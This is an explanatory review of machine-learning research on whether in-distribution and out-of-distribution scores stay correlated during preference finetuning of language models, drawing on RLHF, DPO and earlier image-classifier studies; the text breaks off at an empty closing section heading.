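# Do in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores stay correlated during preference finetuning of language models?

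## What is measured, and how far a model has moved

Preference finetuning is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect judgments from people or an AI judge about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. During training, they usually track a score on data held out from the same collection.

If that score rises for several thousand steps, a team can fairly conclude that the model is improving on data like its training data. The rise may not show that the model is also improving on unfamiliar data, such as other subjects, other styles of answer, or users with other tastes. Results on the two kinds of data are usually called in-distribution (or i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed") and out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) scores. According to some reports, the two scores rise together at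 first but diverge once training has moved the model far from its starting point. Those reports need careful comparison because researchers have meant different things by "score", "unfamiliar" and "far".

### Training with and without a reward model

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Their starting model had already been finetuned on human-written summaries. They had people compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and released about 65,000 of these comparisons. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the starting model so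 that its summaries earned high rewards.

The reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose between two answers. If the answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a judge picks the first with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when the first answer's reward is one point higher. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

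The reinforcement learning step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training data $D$, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its price. To estimate the KL distance, one samples answers from the model in training and averages $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over them. It is zero if nothing has changed. At a distance of 3, the model's answers are typically about twenty times as probable as they were under the starting model.

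Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one way of answering and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The problem of unfamiliar data therefore already arises within RLHF, before any outside test, because a summariser that moves far enough will write summaries unlike any that the labellers compared. Some theoretical work replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, defines the task as maximising the learned reward within such a limit.

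Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the ideal model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

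where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for training a reward model yields the DPO loss, which is the average over all stored pairs of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)}\right),$$

where $\hat r_w$ is the value of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the preferred answer, $y_w$, and $\hat r_l$ its value for the rejected answer, $y_l$. The loss shrinks as the first pulls ahead of the second. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO in this basic form works entirely from stored pairs. The model never writes an answer during training, and the loss therefore contains no direct information about what it would write.

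### What beta and the learning rate do

A formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, makes the role of $\beta$ concrete. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. A model that optimised either objective perfectly would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

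If three out of four raters prefer $y_w$, the term in brackets is 3. Training should then multiply the odds of the preferred answer by 3 with $\beta=1$, by 9 with $\beta=0.5$, and by about 59,000 with $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the model to move very far from its starting point. A large $\beta$ can leave a mistake in place even after perfect training. For example, if the starting model gave the rejected answer five times the probability of the preferred one, it will still favor the rejected answer after the odds triple.

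The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, does not appear in the formula, but it affects how far a run of limited length gets. Real runs end far from the theoretical optimum, so in practice both the learning rate and $\beta$ affect how far the model moves. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters under a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. The best and worst settings ended 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates models by pairwise contests. At that gap, the best would beat the worst about 84% of the time. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, but the worst settings produced models rated below it.

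Comparing runs by their DPO loss can be misleading when they use different values of $\beta$. The loss includes $\beta$, so the same model gets a different loss under a different $\beta$. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates within each value of $\beta$.

### Measuring the distance

In reinforcement learning, the KL distance grows steadily during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They used its square root as their measure, which has become common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses the same measure for DPO and related methods.

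KL distance works well for comparing models produced by the same method, but poorly for comparing models across methods. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the starting model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is selected. The KL distance of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only about 6 for a thousand answers. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL distance for a comparable gain in reward. A model can also change in ways that increase KL distance without raising the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

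Chen and colleagues plotted their results against how far the model's weights had moved, rather than against KL. This distance is easy to compute but has no fixed relation to how much the model's answers change. "Close to the starting model" therefore means something different in their work than in that of Gao and colleagues, even if the same early checkpoints (saved states of the model during a run) are close in both senses.

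The KL distance is also limited because it is averaged over prompts that normally come from the training source, so it measures how far the model has moved in-distribution. A summariser may have a small KL distance on Reddit posts and a large one on news articles.

### Three ways for data to be unfamiliar

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe preference data by the source of the prompts, the sources of the two answers, and the judge who chooses between them. Each can change between training and test. For example, developers might train a summariser on Reddit posts, with summaries from certain models and choices by certain labellers, then test it on data that differs in any of these.

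A prompt shift changes the prompts, for instance from Reddit posts to news articles. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using comparisons between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers had judged the summaries of both the posts and the articles, so the standard of judgment stayed the same.

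In a response shift, the posts stay the same but the summaries come from a different source, such as another company's model. Lin and colleagues created such a shift with UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. They had versions of Llama 3 write new answers to its held-out prompts and had GPT-4 label the new pairs using the dataset's original procedure.

In a preference shift, the posts and summaries stay the same, but the criteria for a better summary change. The new judges might value brevity where the labellers valued coverage. Rafailov and colleagues saw this effect when they tested GPT-4 as a judge by having it compare summaries from their DPO model and a PPO model. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries 47% of the time when the instructions asked only which summary was better, and 54% when they also mentioned concision, so the wording changed which model it preferred overall.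 Human judges chose the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time.

These categories are still coarse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated changes of wording (paraphrased or translated answers) from changes of domain (mathematics and code). Separately trained reward models did better than DPO's built-in reward under changes of wording, but the built-in reward did as well or better under changes of domain. A claim about "o.o.d. performance" is therefore hard to use unless it specifies the shift.

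### Win rate, ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer, such as a human-written summary. Computing it requires the model to write an answer to each prompt.

The other two scores use stored pairs of answers, one labeled preferred and the other rejected. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred answer has the higher reward. The reward is called explicit if it comes from a separate reward model, and implicit if it is the quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss.

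Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy have similar names but can give different results for the same pair. The probabilities below are made up, and are far larger than those of real answers because real answers are many words long.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the starting model | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability after DPO | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.0 | 0.8 |
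| Implicit reward with $\beta=0.1$ | 0.069 | −0.022 |

The implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, because the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected answer. Training has moved the model toward the preferred answer, but the model started out favoring the rejected one. The loss on this pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.648, and by a result of Chen and colleagues it would have to reach 0.616 before the order flipped. A pair can also be correct for ranking accuracy and wrong for reward accuracy, if the model started with the right order and training has weakened that preference without reversing it.

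Ranking accuracy can be lowered by the length of answers, because people tend to prefer longer answers and models tend to give them lower probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or pieces of words), so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Chen and colleagues report ranking accuracy both with and without a correction for length, but they doubt that the corrected figure means much in practice, because nobody yet knows how to sample from length-corrected probabilities.

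Neither accuracy shows what the model will write. In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs in which the preferred answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point once, and the rejected answer was not. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the right answer 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a Hamiltonian cycle when asked for one. An answer can earn a high reward by becoming more probable than before and still be far too improbable to appear.

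Zhang and Ranganath argue more generally that a score should rise with the judge's preference and weight each answer by how often the model gives it. They prove that only win rate, or an average of some increasing function of the judge's preference probability, meets both conditions. Scores on stored pairs fail the second condition because the model may almost never write either answer. The proof does not show that the judge is reliable or that the comparison answers are well chosen, but it does explain why most studies treat win rate as the result that matters and the accuracies as proxies that take less compute.

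### What the correlation is between

Papers on this subject often use Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line, and ranges from −1 for a falling line to 1 for a rising one, with 0 meaning no linear trend. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so any curve that always rises scores 1, even if it isn't straight.

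The choice of data points matters more. They may be checkpoints of one training run, configurations of one recipe (the same model and data under different settings), or finished models that differ in size, data and method. These choices can give opposite answers. For example, a small, a medium and a large model might finish with in-distribution scores of 60, 70 and 80 and out-of-distribution scores of 50, 60 and 70. The correlation across the finished models would be perfect. But if the in-distribution score rose two points late in each run while the out-of-distribution score fell two, the correlation within every run over that stretch would be −1. A developer choosing which model to buy needs the correlation across finished models, while one deciding when to stop training needs the correlation within a run.

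Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, compared checkpoints from a single model's supervised finetuning run to keep model size constant. Larger models tend to do better on both familiar and unfamiliar tests, so a comparison across models largely measures size. Mahadik and colleagues correlated configurations, ranking nine shared combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ at each of five model sizes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared finished models and reported a generalisation gap for each, which is the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in the new one. This gap is not a correlation, and it can stay constant while both scores rise.

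Noise can also hide a relationship that exists, because a very noisy score will correlate poorly with almost anything. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), average reward on held-out prompts showed a clear difference between two training sets, but scores on MT-Bench, a small benchmark of conversations, varied so much between repeated runs that they barely showed any learning.

The most common difficulty is that studies change the metric and the data together. Stiennon and colleagues reported win rates against human summaries on Reddit. For news articles they switched to ratings on a seven-point scale, because their models' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, which would have made a direct comparison unfair. The switch was sensible, but it means the headline numbers cannot be subtracted from each other. In other studies, the metric changes while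 the data stay nearly the same. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate diverged on prompts from the training dataset itself. The measures in *ECHO* (2026) also diverged, on held-out prompts. A correlation may break in this way because one metric scores stored answers and the other scores the model's own, even when no prompt is unfamiliar.

Win rates on two datasets may not be comparable even with the same metric and judge, because a win rate depends as much on the summaries a model is compared against as on the model itself. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO summariser of Rafailov and colleagues won about 61% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 36% on news articles, but the comparison summaries changed along with the articles. Figures from Karouzos and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. Before any finetuning, Llama-3.1-8B won 45% of comparisons on Reddit and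 16% on news, a gap of 29 points that preference finetuning cannot have caused. For OLMo-3-7B, the gap at the same stage was under 3 points. Measuring how finetuning changed the gap therefore requires subtracting the gap that existed beforehand.

The cleanest design applies the same metric to in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, but the results still depend on which metric is chosen. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), a study of classifiers that predates most work on preference finetuning, did this for several metrics. Resistance to inputs altered to mislead the model carried over best to unfamiliar data, while calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, carried over worst.

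## Earlier evidence from classifiers and supervised finetuning

The idea that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores move together comes mostly from work on image classifiers published around 2020. A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so accuracy means the same thing on any dataset that uses those labels. This makes the two scores more directly comparable than they are for a model that writes text.

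When researchers rebuilt the test sets of several well-known benchmarks, following the original procedures closely, accuracy fell, but a model's accuracy on the old test predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. Theory gave little reason to expect such a close match. The standard results only put an upper limit on the gap between a model's accuracy on two datasets, and that limit rises as the datasets become more different. As far as these results go, a model that is right 90% of the time on familiar images could have almost any accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

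### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source and on data from another source. They then plotted one accuracy against the other.

Before fitting a line, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so without rescaling a straight line could fit only part of the range. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

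| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images of ten kinds of object) | A replication of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | A replication of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
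| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also scored CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and these checkpoints fell on the same line as the finished models, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Models trained with different settings, or on as little as 1% of the data, landed elsewhere on the same line. Where this holds, a developer can pick the model with the best in-distribution score and expect it to be the best on the shifted data too.

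The correlation did not hold everywhere. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, the out-of-distribution images came from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, $R^2$ was only 0.44.

Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory of when to expect a line. Suppose that the two classes are round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, each with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $a$ and their spread by $g$, and adds a component of length $b$ in a random direction. Then any linear classifier satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

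$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ood}})-\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{iid}})\right|\;\le\;\frac{b}{g\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, so with many dimensions all classifiers lie close to one line of slope $a/g$. The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier, and the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. The theory also predicts a worse linear fit when the shift changes the shape of the clouds, which may explain the result for noisy images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

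### Effective robustness during finetuning

A model's effective robustness is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts from its in-distribution score, so it is positive for a model above the line.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted such a line for CIFAR-10 and a replication called CIFAR-10.1. By their fit, a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and a model with 95% should get about 87.8%. If a model scored 90% and 82% halfway through finetuning and finished at 95% and 87.8%, its effective robustness would drop from 2.5 points to zero, even though its out-of-distribution accuracy rose by almost six points.

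A model can also have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. If the finished model in the example guessed at random half the time, it would be nearly useless, scoring 52.5% and 48.9%, but it would be about 8.5 points above the line.

Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of pretrained networks after every epoch of finetuning. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned on CIFAR-10. Others were pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and finetuned on ImageNet. In both cases effective robustness rose, peaked in the middle of finetuning and then declined, reaching zero on the replicated test sets as training converged. Networks trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any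 point. The pattern appeared with different learning rates and loss functions, and whether finetuning changed the whole network or only its last layer.

The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining data. An extra round of finetuning on a smaller dataset before the final task lowered the peak by about one point. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every model in the comparison group had misclassified, 237 images in all. Inspecting them by hand revealed no pattern. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining had exposed the network to examples unlike those in the finetuning data.

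Forgetting did not appear to cause the later decline in effective robustness when tested, though it seems an obvious explanation. A network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet examples back into training kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness. Neither reusing the pretraining labels nor changing the difficulty of the examples during training helped.

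The decline was only partial on some tests. By the end of training, one network had lost its advantage on the ImageNet replication and was on the line, but it was still somewhat above the line on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, two test sets that differ more from ImageNet.

In both this work and the reports on preference finetuning, the relation between the two scores changes during a run, but in different directions. The image networks left the common line early and returned to it at the end, whereas in the preference finetuning reports the two scores agree early and separate late. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still rising while the image networks lost effective robustness, so its correlation with in-distribution accuracy across those checkpoints would be positive. In both cases, late in-distribution progress brought less out-of-distribution progress than one would have predicted.

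### When the correlation turns negative

The following year, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* tested the line on a larger scale, with more than 31,000 finetuned networks and 172 pairs of datasets. It reported a clear line for only some pairs. On others, models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy differed widely in out-of-distribution accuracy, all the models failed on the out-of-distribution data, or the points formed no pattern. But higher in-distribution accuracy did not systematically go with lower out-of-distribution accuracy on any pair, and the paper concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy was still a good strategy.

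Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, disagreed. They went back to Camelyon17 and took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten further seeds, for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. When they plotted the results for each pretrained network separately, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on data from the new hospital in nearly every plot. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, though, and some of the patterns are visible only on close inspection.

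To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained further classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different image features. In some plots of these classifiers, out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy, peaked and then fell. This is the closest precedent in the older literature for a positive correlation that later breaks down. However, each point is a separate model trained with an unusual method, not a checkpoint from a single run. The plots therefore show that networks can have these combinations of accuracies, but not that ordinary training passes through them in that order.

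Their evidence from ordinary training runs includes two text datasets. They finetuned BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and tested it on papers from a different period. The epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was a poor choice for the other period. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the two scores peaked at different epochs when they finetuned the whole model, but this conflict almost vanished when they trained only a new last layer. That fits the idea that the scores stay aligned while a model remains near its starting point, although training one layer also limits what the model can learn. Of five datasets besides Camelyon17, four showed a negative relation between the scores to some extent, and the fifth, on hospital readmissions, showed a mostly positive one.

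Their explanation is a shortcut feature, such as an image background that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. They prove for linear regression that adding such a feature lowers the in-distribution error and raises the out-of-distribution error if the feature's reliability changes enough between the two distributions. A similar small example also produces a turning point. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from a reliable feature, whose error has variance 1, and a shortcut, whose error has variance 0.25 in training but 4 on unfamiliar data. The two errors are independent. The model puts weight $w$ on the shortcut and $1-w$ on the reliable feature, so its mean squared error is $(1-w)^2+0.25w^2$ in-distribution and $(1-w)^2+4w^2$ out-of-distribution.

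| Weight on the shortcut | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

If training gradually raises the weight on the shortcut from 0 to 0.8, the best value in-distribution, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution error fall until the weight reaches 0.2. After that, in-distribution error keeps falling while out-of-distribution error rises, even though the data and training method stay the same.

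Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. They also proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

### How a study can miss it

Teney and colleagues attribute the absence of a negative relation in the larger study to its choice of models. They took their own 1,000 classifiers, kept only those trained for ten epochs, and put all ten pretrained networks in one plot. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different out-of-distribution accuracy, as *Assaying* had reported for some pairs.

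In that plot, fixing the number of epochs removed most of the variation that formed the pattern, and pooling the networks hid the rest behind differences between them. Keeping only the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score from each run, as many benchmarks recommended, causes the same problem because it discards any checkpoint that scored lower in-distribution but higher out-of-distribution. This practice relies on the two scores being positively correlated, yet it removes data that could show they are not.

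This criticism shows that earlier studies could have missed negative relations, but it does not show how common they are. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to estimate.

Pooling test examples can also mislead. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that accuracy on the line often results from averaging over mixed examples. Its method, OODSelect, searches the out-of-distribution data for coherent subsets on which the correlation does not hold. The average out-of-distribution score may therefore rise with the in-distribution score while the model gets worse on some groups of examples.

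Whether the two scores move together also depends on the kind of shift, even within the same type of run. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) finetuned vision models with seven methods. In the runs that tested resistance to attack, they scored the models every 50 steps at the start. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, accuracy on images altered to fool the model rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. But when Li and colleagues trained on one style of image and tested on others, such as photographs and clip art, out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy and then levelled off. Both fell slightly after convergence, which they attribute to ordinary overfitting.

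### Language models and partial correlation

In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues studied the question in larger language models. They finetuned OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To keep the labels consistent across datasets, they removed the neutral pairs and had the models answer yes or no. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from either SNLI, which is based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers many genres, and tracked its accuracy on that dataset and seven others throughout training.

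Some of the seven tests are ordinary inference tests, such as SciTail, which uses science exam questions. Others are designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, such as PAWS, which contains sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings. The largest models trained on SNLI differed in which tests they did well on, as these average accuracies over three runs show. Chance accuracy is 50%.

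| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models' in-distribution scores are within two points of each other. OPT scores 16 points higher than the other model on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS, so neither model is more robust on both datasets.

Boglioni and colleagues examined whether a checkpoint that does well on one out-of-distribution test also does well on another. A plain correlation would mostly reflect that many scores rise as the model learns the task, so they used partial correlation to remove this effect. For each out-of-distribution test, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its in-distribution score, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated the remainders between tests.

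For example, suppose the curves predict that a checkpoint will score 70% on one test and 60% on another, and it scores 73% and 58%. It differs from the predictions by +3 and −2 points. If most checkpoints that score above the prediction on the first test score below it on the second, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rise throughout the run.

The results had no consistent sign, and the same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow with model size, and training on SNLI gave similar results to training on MNLI. Predicting with straight lines instead of curves made little difference. OPT's out-of-distribution scores varied widely during training, while OLMo2's stayed fairly steady.

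Once the in-distribution score is accounted for, a better-than-expected score on one out-of-distribution test does little to predict scores on the others. A study that reports a break in correlation on a single test set may therefore have found something specific to that test and that model. This result doesn't show that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores stop being correlated, because partial correlation removes that relation before the out-of-distribution scores are compared. In some runs the raw in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores were correlated, most clearly for OPT 30B trained on SNLI.

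The experiment was also small, with three runs per model in each setting. The in-distribution accuracy of OLMo2 32B on MNLI varied by about 12 points between runs. Some of the leftover correlations could be due to noise or to a trend that the curves failed to capture. Boglioni and colleagues also could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining.

### From choosing labels to writing answers

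Of the measures used in preference finetuning, reward accuracy is the most similar to those in these experiments, because it is in effect the accuracy of a two-way classifier. One could plot reward accuracy on in-distribution pairs against reward accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs. With enough models scored on both datasets to fit a line, one could also measure effective robustness.

The classifier evidence applies less directly to win rate, because a language model writes new answers at every checkpoint, while a classifier's test images stay the same throughout training. The answers being judged therefore change even when the prompts do not. RLHF also favors answers that the reward model overrates, so the direction of the shift depends on the reward model's errors. In that situation, the theory of Miller and colleagues no longer predicts a linear relationship. By analogy, the early peak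 that Li and colleagues saw on deliberately altered images may be a better guide to win rate than their results across image styles, but no classifier experiment can confirm this.

It also matters whether the model was already trained before finetuning. The strongest evidence for a stable correlation came from networks trained only on the dataset in question, whose checkpoints stayed on the line throughout training. Preference finetuning starts from an already trained model. The runs of Andreassen and colleagues and the text experiments of Teney and colleagues are closer to this setup, and in both, the relation between the scores changed during training.

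## Measurements taken during preference finetuning

No published study appears to have followed a model through preference finetuning and plotted its in-distribution score against the same score on unfamiliar prompts. Boglioni and colleagues tracked one metric on several test sets during a single run, a design that would work here, but they applied it to supervised finetuning. The closest published measurements concern response shift, where the prompts stay familiar and researchers compare how well a model ranks stored answers with how good its own answers are. The claim that scores agree only near the starting model comes from this kind of experiment.

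*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* comes closest to measuring prompt shift over a run. It compares two training sets whose answers came from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One set used prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the other used synthetic prompts. On held-out LMSYS prompts, training on synthetic prompts led to lower rewards than training on LMSYS, averaged over three runs, so prompt shift reduced rewards. But the comparison doesn't include scores on held-out synthetic prompts, so the synthetic runs have no in-distribution score to correlate with their out-of-distribution score. The LMSYS runs could have provided both, since MT-Bench uses different prompts, but the MT-Bench scores were too noisy to show a trend.

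*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on unfamiliar prompts and on unfamiliar answers. Accuracy dropped in both cases, but the reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar answers. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores become less correlated when the answers are unfamiliar, the correlation could therefore weaken less, or not at all, when only the prompts are.

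### Ranking accuracy and win rate in one DPO run

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers chose the better of two chatbot replies. At successive checkpoints they measured ranking accuracy on the dataset's reply pairs. They also had the model answer 500 prompts from the training set and used GPT-4 to compare these answers with the starting model's.

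Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose and were highly correlated. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, so the correlation became negative. Win rate began to fall within the first epoch, while the loss on test data was still falling. A developer watching for the rise in test loss that marks ordinary overfitting would therefore have seen no reason to stop.

Ranking accuracy and win rate use the same prompts, but ranking accuracy uses replies that Anthropic's models wrote and crowdworkers judged, while win rate uses Pythia's own replies, judged by GPT-4. Because the replies, the judge and the metric all change together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the response shift from the effects of changing the judge and the metric.

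The movements were also small. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. Pythia 2.8B ranks about 46% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly before any finetuning, so if the starting model was similar, ranking accuracy rose by at most about five points. A win rate from 500 prompts has a margin of error of about four points. Chen and colleagues analyzed ranking accuracy on three model types with three random seeds each, but they report the comparison with win rate for only one Pythia run.

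Their other experiment varies the influence of the starting model on the loss. Let $m$ be the log of the odds that the model gives the preferred answer over the rejected one, $\log\big(\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$, and let $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the starting model. The modified loss for a pair is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta(m-\gamma m_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\gamma=0$ the starting model drops out of the loss. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, for five epochs each, and compared the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction for values of 1.25 and above. They conclude that the two scores move together when the starting model has a strong influence.

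This evidence is thinner than that of the checkpoints. Only four of the nine models lie in the range where the scores agree, and ordinary DPO is not among them. A large $\gamma$ also does not simply hold a model near its starting point. A model that minimised the modified loss perfectly would have

$$m=\gamma m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is again the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. If the starting model's odds for a pair are 1 to 5 and raters are evenly split, ordinary DPO leaves the odds alone, but $\gamma=2$ pushes them to 1 to 25. A strong influence in this sense can exaggerate the starting model's preferences. Chen and colleagues did also plot the nine models by how far their weights had moved, and the two scores again rose together at short distances.

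### Where win rate peaks

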